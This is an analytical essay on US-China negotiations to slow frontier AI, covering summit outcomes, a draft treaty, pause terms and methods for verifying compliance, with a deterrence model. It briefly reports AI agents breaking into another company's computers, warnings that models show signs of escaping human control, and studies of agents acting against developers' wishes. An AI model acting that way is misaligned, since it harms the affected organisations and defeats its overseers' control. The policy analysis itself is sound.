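The American public seems more willing than the president to slow AI development. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain but finds little data for most other countries. But people may answer differently once a rival seems to be cheating, as Americans did about nuclear tests in 1961.

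### The Chinese position

Xi has sounded more cautious than Trump. In Shenzhen he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had made much the same point in Washington in September. He did not say anyone should develop AI more slowly.

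China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. These standards could slow development if developers had to pass a test before training or using a new model, but would have little effect on it if they covered only products on sale.

Later that month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Qiushi* is written mainly for party officials, so the essay is less likely than a diplomatic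 speech to be aimed at pleasing foreigners. But it doesn't commit the government to anything, and officials can publish a warning without intending to act on it.

Some Chinese scientists had already gone further. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers met Western colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, in Beijing. Together they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A government that enforced this rule would directly slow recursive self-improvement.

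Chinese companies have promised less. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments to test their models and be more open about safety, but they did not specify when they would stop development. Zhipu's signature on the Seoul pledge is still the clearest promise by a leading Chinese developer not to build a model if it cannot keep the risks within limits.

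Many Chinese commentators distrust American motives. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships China formed with 28 countries in July, and argued that further American restrictions would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. But a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, and credited the leaders' May meeting with making dialogue on the subject more pragmatic.

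China risks little by calling for caution while it is behind, because it would catch up if only the United States slowed. Agreeing to a joint freeze would be better evidence that it is sincere, because a freeze could preserve the American lead, as Eisenhower's advisers expected a nuclear test ban to do in 1958. But the Chinese government also has its own reasons to be afraid of AI, since a ruling party that cares so much about control presumably does not want an AI that nobody controls.

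### What the leaders put in writing

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start official talks on AI, and their governments held the first ones under Trump in September. After Xi's state visit later that month, both governments published lists of results that included a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline.

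Even these short texts differ. According to Berkowitz, the White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The American version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), sets the next round of talks for "by November", while the Chinese version has "in November".

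More importantly, neither government has explained what counts as an incident or what it would tell the other. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face's, Washington would presumably use the channel. It is much less clear that Washington would report an escape that harmed nobody, or a test showing that an unreleased model could carry out such a break-in. Those early warnings would be the most useful to a government deciding whether to slow down.

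The November meeting in Shenzhen produced larger claims with less documentation. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement but did not define the guardrails either. Xinhua's account mentions no guardrails and attributes no remarks about AI to Trump.

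Bessent announced the most specific result in a television interview the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also gave two narrower versions, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. The broadest version would prevent a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the narrowest would allow it if a person had ordered the operation. According to Voice of America, the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

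| Point | American source | Chinese source | In both governments' texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | White House list, September | Official list, September | Yes |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House list, September | Official list, September | Yes |
| AI always under human control | None | Xi, in Xinhua's account of November | No |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's remarks, November | None | No |
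| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November | None | No |
| Slower development | None | None | No |

Both governments could keep every promise in the table without slowing AI development. A rule about who orders an attack does not limit how fast a company trains its next model. The meetings did create a forum for negotiating such a limit, and no such forum existed at the start of Trump's second term.

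Other governments and the United Nations are asking for more. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Trump had rejected global regulation four days earlier. Two weeks before Guterres spoke, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents but, according to The Next Web, set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

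Neither initiative can substitute for an agreement between the United States and China, whose companies train nearly all frontier models. Other countries would matter more once those two had stopped, because one of the others might then catch up. The Paris Call could also give them practice in sharing alerts, which the American and Chinese governments have yet to define.

### What the draft treaty would require

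The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It would stop progress towards superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task) until developers could build it safely, which Scher's team thinks might take decades. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement and could admit other members.

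The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would have covered DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly four and five times the limit to train, respectively. Existing models could stay in use.

Nobody would be allowed to keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would need 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and almost five years to reach the threshold for the ban.

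If better methods cut the computation a model needs by two-thirds each year, one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the treaty's limit in a little over four years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. The research ban is probably the hardest part for either government to accept, because it would have to tell scientists which ideas they may not pursue. The two countries would offer other states security and access to AI in return for joining, put pressure on those that refused, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

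Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also write that "there does not yet exist the political will" for such a treaty, and intend it to be ready when leaders become alarmed enough.

They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Whether a government would stop at 10% depends on how much it values survival compared with control of advanced AI. In Gan's game, when a mutual pause would remove the danger completely and the rival has already paused, a country that puts the risk of advancing at 10% prefers to stay paused if it values survival at least two and a half times as much as control. Most people presumably value survival far more than that. If governments refuse such a deal, the reason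 is therefore more likely to be that their leaders doubt the 10% estimate, or doubt that the rival would stop, than that they value control so highly. Evidence about the danger and about compliance could change these beliefs, so governments could still develop the political will that the treaty needs.

### Plan A and its dates

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is slower to begin. Under the plan, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Lifland gives Plan A and the 2025 draft treaty, which he calls Plan S, as examples of a deal the United States could try to negotiate.

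Plan A needs political will to last much longer than the months that most of 2026's diplomacy took. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his successor would probably sign the agreement. It would then have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 before the restart, and a candidate could win either one by promising to leave. China has no such elections, but its commitment would probably have to survive a change of leader too, because Xi would be 87 by the end of 2040.

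The start date is also a risk. If Anthropic's Jack Clark is right that models might be capable of full recursive self-improvement by mid-2028, the most dangerous period could begin before the agreement takes effect in 2029, and some other form of restraint would be needed until then. But a later start would give the governments more time to build trust and develop inspection methods, and more evidence about the danger.

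### How a pause would end

A government is more likely to begin a pause if it knows how the pause can end. Suppose a government thinks AI is equally likely to be too dangerous to develop for the next ten years or safe enough already. For each year of a pause, the government gains 2 units of benefit if AI is dangerous and loses 4 if AI is safe.

- A fixed ten-year pause is worth ½ × 20 − ½ × 40 = −10, so the government refuses.
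- With a review after two years that ends the pause if AI is safe, it is worth ½ × 20 − ½ × 8 = +6, so the same government signs.

However, the government would refuse again if the review would wrongly continue the pause in more than about 38% of cases where AI was safe. A review that ended the pause too early would make the pause less valuable to the governments most worried about the danger.

Finke's paper is mainly about such terms. It examines eight groups of agreements, including the nuclear, biological and ozone treaties, and finds that none specifies what would show that its purpose had been achieved. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied country can leave. Nobody wants biological weapons to return, but most countries would eventually want to resume AI development, so an AI agreement cannot copy this approach entirely.

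Finke considers several conditions for loosening a limit on training and rates them by how accurately they track the danger, how easily governments could verify them, and how much freedom they leave each country:

| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | National freedom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | Developers prepare to race when it arrives |
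| A country withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Others may dispute its reasons |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Someone could cause an incident to prolong the pause |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | A country could block it by staying out |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Experts disagree about what is enough |

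The "medium" rating for a lack of incidents seems too high. During a pause, people would be using old models, and the good behaviour of those models would be weak evidence of how a much more capable successor would behave. Progress on safety is the most important condition, but Lifland and Amodei differ on it by many years.

Finke therefore recommends applying the limits at once for five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for loosening them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the member states would then have to accept them. If the states could not agree, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end.

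This compromise would help governments with different beliefs to sign, since neither has to accept the other's view of the danger at the start. It favours the less worried side, because an extension needs agreement. A country that wanted to resume could refuse both the conditions and the extension, and the limits would lapse after five years. If the limits instead continued until both sides agreed to loosen them, the more worried country could veto any loosening, and a sceptical government would probably not sign. Given Trump's public views, the version that lapses has a better chance in Washington.

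A five-year term that started when the agreement was signed would also not fit Plan A. Limits signed in 2029 would expire in 2034, a year before the pause, and the two-year extension would prolong them only to 2036. If the term started with the pause in 2035, it would end in 2040, when development restarts under the plan.

Finke would also let a country withdraw at four months' notice after an extraordinary event, mainly in case a state outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the members should be able to respond before the newcomer overtakes them. Without this risk, Finke would omit the right to withdraw, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. But that treaty is a poor argument for omitting the right, because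 it allowed any member to end it at two years' notice, and Japan did so in 1934.

The two countries' relative positions at the end of a pause matter as much as its end date. The United States would want to keep some of its lead, which Finke puts at about seven months, while China would not want a pause that kept it in second place indefinitely. If both train under the same limit for five years, the gap will probably shrink, because China can learn from published American work and a limit on computation makes America's extra chips less useful. The United States might therefore ask for a shorter pause, or for limits on research as well as training, while China might ask for a longer pause or an end to the chip controls. These disputes would arise even if both governments agreed about the danger.

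### Who should move first

Lifland wants the United States to pause before there is a deal, partly to "signal seriousness to China". If talks failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing and look for ways to slow China down. The best argument for this is that China has little reason to believe American warnings about AI while American companies are racing. Pausing would require the United States to give something up, and China could respond without first having to trust the United States.

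If the United States paused alone, it would have very little time before China caught up to negotiate limits on computation and research, and the terms for restarting. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold talks, but took more than four months to agree on an incident channel, in September, and the channel restricts nobody. The test ban of 1963 took only seven weeks from Kennedy's speech, but it followed years of negotiation. A pause would have a much better chance of succeeding if the two sides had already settled most of the text of an agreement.

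China might also misread an American pause. Commentators who took a request for talks as a sign of American weakness could see a pause the same way, or suspect that American companies were still developing AI in secret.

Amodei proposes that the United States and its allies slow down within their lead and coordinate with China as far as possible. He lists global coordination last of his three steps but does not insist on that order. In November he praised the White House for setting up the incident channel. His plan risks less than Lifland's, and Trump or a successor could carry out much of it without China's consent. But unless China joins, the delay can last no longer than the lead, and keeping the chip controls gives China less reason to join. If making AI safe takes one or two years, the plan might be enough with some help from China, but it will not be enough if the work takes ten.

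Trump and Bessent say publicly that the United States should not slow at all. This position makes sense if the danger is small, or if nearly all of it comes from China. It is weak if American models are a large part of the danger, which is hard to deny after the break-ins of 2026. It also assumes that China would never accept a limit on its own development, which the United States has not tested by proposing one.

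The United States could test whether China would join a pause before starting one itself. Like Eisenhower with nuclear tests in 1958, the president could offer to halt a defined activity from a given date, at first for one year, if China did the same. If China refused, the United States would have lost only some diplomatic effort, and both sides in the American debate would have learned something about the Chinese government. This seems a better first step than pausing alone, provided each country can see that the other has stopped the activity.

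### Signs of a change of mind

Statements about human control are weak evidence because both governments can make them without giving anything up and interpret them as they like. A change in American policy would be easier to believe if the president named a condition under which he would have the companies slow down, or if Washington offered to relax some chip controls in return for limits on Chinese training. An offer to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres would be stronger evidence still, since many people in Congress would oppose it.

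In China, it would mean more if Xi repeated the *Qiushi* warning about human survival in his own name than if another journal did. The promised legislation will be more revealing than such statements. A law that let a regulator halt a model's training, not only its sale, would show that the government had prepared to slow its own companies. The strongest evidence would be a regulator using that power against a leading developer such as DeepSeek while American companies were still advancing. A delay caused by a chip shortage could look the same from outside, so foreign observers would need to know the reason for the delay.

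The clearest sign of agreement would be the same number in both governments' texts, such as a limit on computation or a date for a halt. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They are very unlikely to agree to limit development by then, but they could realistically agree on a definition of the incidents they must report. The wording of that definition would show how much each government is willing to tell the other about its most advanced models.

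## Checking compliance, and how long an agreement can hold

Even an inspection that often misses cheating can persuade a government to pause, because the government doesn't need to be certain that its rival has stopped. Suppose the government puts the risk from advancing at 40%. By the earlier calculation, it should pause if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too, but it starts out only 50% sure. Suppose also that inspectors would clear an honest country 95% of the time and a cheating one 40% of the time. If they clear the rival, the government's confidence rises to about 70%, which is enough for it to pause.

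When countries perceive a lower risk, each would gain by cheating even if it were sure the other would comply, so monitoring has to remove the incentive to cheat. A *breakout* is a secret advance by one party while the other keeps to an agreed pause, and the *response window* is the time the other has to respond before that advance becomes decisive. Monitoring deters a breakout if it is likely enough to expose it within that window.

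### Finding the chips

Most plans for verification begin with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the methods that the United States and China could use on each other, assuming that any cheat would have the resources of a state. In the simplest method, each side declares its data centres, and foreign inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

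Inspectors at declared sites cannot find chips that nobody declared. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. For chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and challenge inspections of suspicious sites.

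A few missing chips could matter a great deal. The draft treaty would leave groups of 16 chips unmonitored. Five such groups, or 80 chips, could complete a run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a year, if linking them didn't slow them down. About 500 groups, or 8,000 chips, could reach 10²⁶ operations in the same time, which is the threshold in California's frontier AI law. Those 8,000 chips would have cost roughly $250 million in 2025, which a large state could easily afford.

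Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would show the farthest the chip could be from that server. A reply within two thousandths of a second, for example, puts the chip within 300 kilometres. This would let both sides avoid many visits and would reveal only a general location. But each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, so the method needs chips that are harder to tamper with.

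### Finding out what the chips are doing

A data centre can record every job its chips run and use these records to show that the chips had too little time left over for a forbidden job. Inspectors could check the records by rerunning a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust.

The records must be nearly complete to rule out a forbidden run. In 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. At 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run at the draft treaty's limit uses about 700,000 of them, so the records would have to account for all but 0.3% of the chip-hours. Dean and Larsen hope to keep the error in their logging scheme to about 6%. That may be good enough to check a cap on the share of computing power that goes to research, but under the treaty's limit it could hide about 19 forbidden runs. An agreement that limits shares is therefore much easier to check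 than one that bans every run above a low threshold.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about restricting the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of updates is about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, while a page of text sent to a customer is a few kilobytes. A group of 128 chips with a slow enough outside connection could therefore serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors could check the connection without seeing any code, and the equipment needs only minor changes. But the group could still train a model by itself, and would reach the draft treaty's limit in about seven and a half months.

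A more ambitious method attaches a secure processor to each chip. The processor compares the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job and reports only whether they match. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could take less than two years to design and test, and could then be added to existing chips. Most of the other technical methods in their survey also needed years of research.

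### Spies and whistleblowers

None of these methods detects a new idea, which a researcher may find with a few chips or none. Scher and colleagues would enforce the draft treaty's ban on research mainly through interviews and whistleblowers. Staff can report almost anything they have seen, including plans that have not yet used any computing power. Scher and Thiergart expect such programmes to work well, but a cheating government would choose its staff carefully and could threaten them.

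Intelligence agencies already operate without the rival's permission and can look for unexplained electricity use or chip purchases. But it is hard to tell from outside a building what its chips are computing, unlike detecting an atmospheric nuclear test.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | What each side admits to having | Undeclared sites | Available now |
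| Inspectors who count chips | That declared chips exist and stay put | Hidden chips; how chips are used | Available now, with access |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Chips with stolen keys | Needs more secure chips |
| Job records, partly re-run | How chips spent their time | Unrecorded jobs | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Limited connections | That chips cannot join a large run | Small runs and experiments | Needs minor changes to equipment |
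| Secure processors | Whether a job matches its description | Chips without the processor | Under two years for one version |
| Intelligence gathering | Signs of hidden sites | What the chips compute | Available now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Plans, research and concealment | Whatever loyal or frightened staff hide | Available now, better with legal protection |
| Embedded evaluators | Training and decisions inside a company | Other companies; work hidden from them | Early trials |

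### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies that want to reassure one another can allow much more intrusive checks than rival states can. Nolan reported that Anthropic called in August for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". On 12 September, Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. The evaluators are to check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

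Such access is still voluntary. Three days before Amodei's essay, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing.

Anthropic has since made progress on outside evaluation. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access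 to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain categories of information, and it decides what those categories cover. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators.

The first large test of this arrangement showed how much that power matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret it.

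A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". According to White's summary of the findings, Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to withhold a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument, since the committee does not compete with Anthropic, though a leak could still help the companies that do.

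Earlier reviews had fewer difficulties. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. That report covered the risk that AI agents would act against their developers' wishes, whereas the October assessment covered how Anthropic speeds up its research, which a competitor would like to know.

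This helps somewhat with checking a pause, because whether a company has started a training run is a much simpler question than how fast its research is going. An evaluator could publish the answer without revealing how the company trains its models. That could settle the doubts about whether Anthropic's November delay was real, if the evaluator could see all the company's computing power, including what it rents.

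OpenAI has gone less far. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman promised employee-level access, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the promise, because each assessor gets only the access its assigned task requires. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

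An evaluator assigned a specific task can do it well and still miss a training run elsewhere in the company. To verify a pause, evaluators need to be able to inspect parts of the company they haven't been invited to see.

### What deterrence costs

Gan calculates how much monitoring an agreement between two countries needs and whether they would pay for it. In the earlier payoff table, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully and 1.0 in a race. If the other country discovers the breakout in time, it resumes development, and the country that cheated gets only the race payoff of 1.0.

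If a breakout has a chance P of being discovered, it is worth 3.2 − 2.2P on average. That equals the payoff from cooperating, 2.5, when P is about 0.32. A one-in-three chance of getting caught is therefore enough to deter a country with these payoffs.

Gan then turns this chance into a rate of monitoring. If discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month, the chance of at least one in a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). The calculation has three steps:

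- **Temptation:** deterrence requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. The 2.2 is what a successful cheat gains over a race, and the 1.5 is what cooperation gains over a race.
- **Monitoring needed:** with a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout.
- **Willingness to pay:** Gan sets the cost to each country at 27m. Since cooperation gains each of them 1.5, neither would pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month.

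The countries can agree because deterring a breakout takes 0.032 findings a month, and they would pay for up to 0.056. But if a country tried to break out anyway, it would succeed about 68% of the time at the lower rate and 51% of the time at the higher one. Cutting that to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

Such an agreement therefore depends on each government judging its rival's ambitions correctly. If control of advanced AI is worth 8 to both countries instead of 4, the chance of discovering a violation must rise from 32% to 50%. Both would still pay for this much checking at the start, because they would also gain more from cooperating, but the agreement could not last as long.

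The required rate seems low enough for whistleblowers to contribute a good deal. If 500 people knew about a secret programme, each would need only about a 1 in 16,000 chance of exposing it each month. But the Soviet biological weapons programme shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. It had dozens of facilities but only one defector in almost 18 years, a rate of about 0.005 a month, which is less than a sixth of the rate required in Gan's example.

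### Why the agreement weakens

During a pause the two countries' models stay as they are, but in Gan's simulation their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A country that breaks out later has more chips for the same research, so it catches up sooner. The response window therefore shrinks even though the visible gap in capability stays the same.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
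|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 neither country would choose to pay for the monitoring. The limit is month 18.9, when the window falls to 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months. Those 18.9 months are less than a third of the five-year pause in Plan A, even though that plan includes declared computing power, chip counts, audited data centres and open research.

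Cheaper monitoring helps most. The countries would never sign at double the cost, but at half the cost they can afford a window as short as 3.4 months, and the agreement holds at least until month 31.8. At that point, a 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed, so Gan's game stops applying, though cooperation has not failed.

A promise to do equal safety research, verified along with the pause, also makes the agreement last longer. In the simulation, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month joint pause by about a third. Gan applies that reduction to the risk in the game, which falls from 10% to 6.8%. The value of cooperation becomes 2.6, cheating becomes less tempting, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

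Slow decisions also make the limit come sooner. If a government needs one month to restart its programme after a discovery, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. With a two-month delay, it moves to month 10.9. A president who has to consult Congress, allies and the companies could easily take that long.

Gan treats the growth of computing power as given, but governments could limit it. If they stopped companies from adding chips during the pause, the response window in these equations would stay at 12 months and the agreement would not weaken in this way. This would be expensive for those that need more chips to serve their customers. A cheaper version might allow new chips only if they had restricted connections or could not be used for training.

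### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the value of control and the cost of monitoring without evidence for either, and other reasonable choices change the result a great deal, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. If copying the leader accounts for 61% of the follower's early progress instead of 81%, the agreement ends at month 8. At 41%, it ends after two and a half months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would not be deterred even at the start, unless monitoring cost about half what Gan assumed. China's growing supply of its own chips could therefore make an agreement harder to keep.

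The perceived danger also has to be neither too high nor too low. With the much higher risks from Gan's own simulation, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, the leader would be too frightened to restart in response to cheating. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the parties gain so little from cooperating that the agreement ends almost immediately.

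Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader resumes after 36 months and still reaches the top level of capability first, in month 39.6. If only the final result matters, the follower gains little from such a breakout, so less is needed to deter it. But Gan's assumption is right if a temporary lead is enough to disable the other side's programme.

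False alarms may be the most important thing Gan's model leaves out. If monitoring produced one false finding every 50 months on average, the chance of at least one during a 36-month pause would be about 51%. A government that restarted development after each finding would probably end the pause when no one had cheated, and one that waited for confirmation would use up the time it had to respond. The model also leaves out repeated renewals, which could discourage cheating because a country that expects to gain from many more years of cooperation has more to lose.

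### When openness is a danger

A government may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to reassure a rival can threaten a country's security. Gan cites their argument but leaves this risk out of the game, in which the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses.

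The argument also applies to AI. A rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets for sabotage. An inspector who can tell what a chip is computing may learn how the other side trains its models, and a follower that learns this catches up faster, which shortens the response window that the inspection was meant to protect. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions, although the rivals in that case were other companies.

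Even a modest loss from openness can prevent an agreement. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 0.64 more than a race at the start, after both sides have paid for monitoring. If either country would lose more than that from openness, it refuses to sign. If the loss is 0.3, the agreement lasts about twelve months instead of nineteen.

Engineers have suggested several ways to check compliance without exposing secrets. The secure processor would report whether a job was permitted without revealing the job, and limits on connections make it unnecessary to read any code. To test each other's models, the countries could use *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a chip that run only programs both sides have approved. Neither side would then see the other's model weights or test questions. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could inspect secret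 material and report only its conclusion.

These ideas answer Coe and Vaynman's objection in principle, but the least intrusive methods are also the least ready. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to protect secrets from a determined state, and consider a data centre that both countries trust "a tall order". An AI inspector would be harder still, since each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart rightly point out that physical access can often replace missing technology, but such access is also what worries the security services most. The objection is therefore strong against an agreement signed next year, but may be much weaker against one signed after several years of engineering.

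### How much checking would be enough

For the United States and China, a reasonable minimum is a 50% chance of discovering a breakout while there is still time to respond. Gan's example needs only 32%, but neither government can be sure how much the other wants to win, and 50% still deters a rival that values control twice as much as the example assumes. At first, each government needs that 50% chance of discovering a breakout within about a year. After a year of pausing, the limit falls to about eight months, minus the time the government needs to act.

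The governments could test how well inspections work before relying on them. Each could hide a few harmless violations, such as an undeclared group of chips or a false job record, and see how many the other's inspectors found in time. If inspectors found five out of ten, and both governments still wanted them there after learning what they had seen, an agreement would be feasible. A renewable first pause of one year would suit such a system better than a fixed pause of five years.

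American companies could reach that point much sooner, because they would need to trust one another for only a few weeks or months at a time. Evaluators inside every leading company would be enough, if they could see all its computing power and publish, without its permission, whether a specified activity had stopped. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is fairly close to this and OpenAI's is further away. Google and Meta have let METR study internal models, which is a much smaller concession.

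Washington and Beijing could begin with declarations and inspections, then replace some of the inspections with secure processors as these became available. In Gan's example, methods that halved the cost of monitoring before month 18.9 would keep the agreement going for at least another year. The processors could take up to two years to develop, so governments that want them by then would have to start building them before signing.
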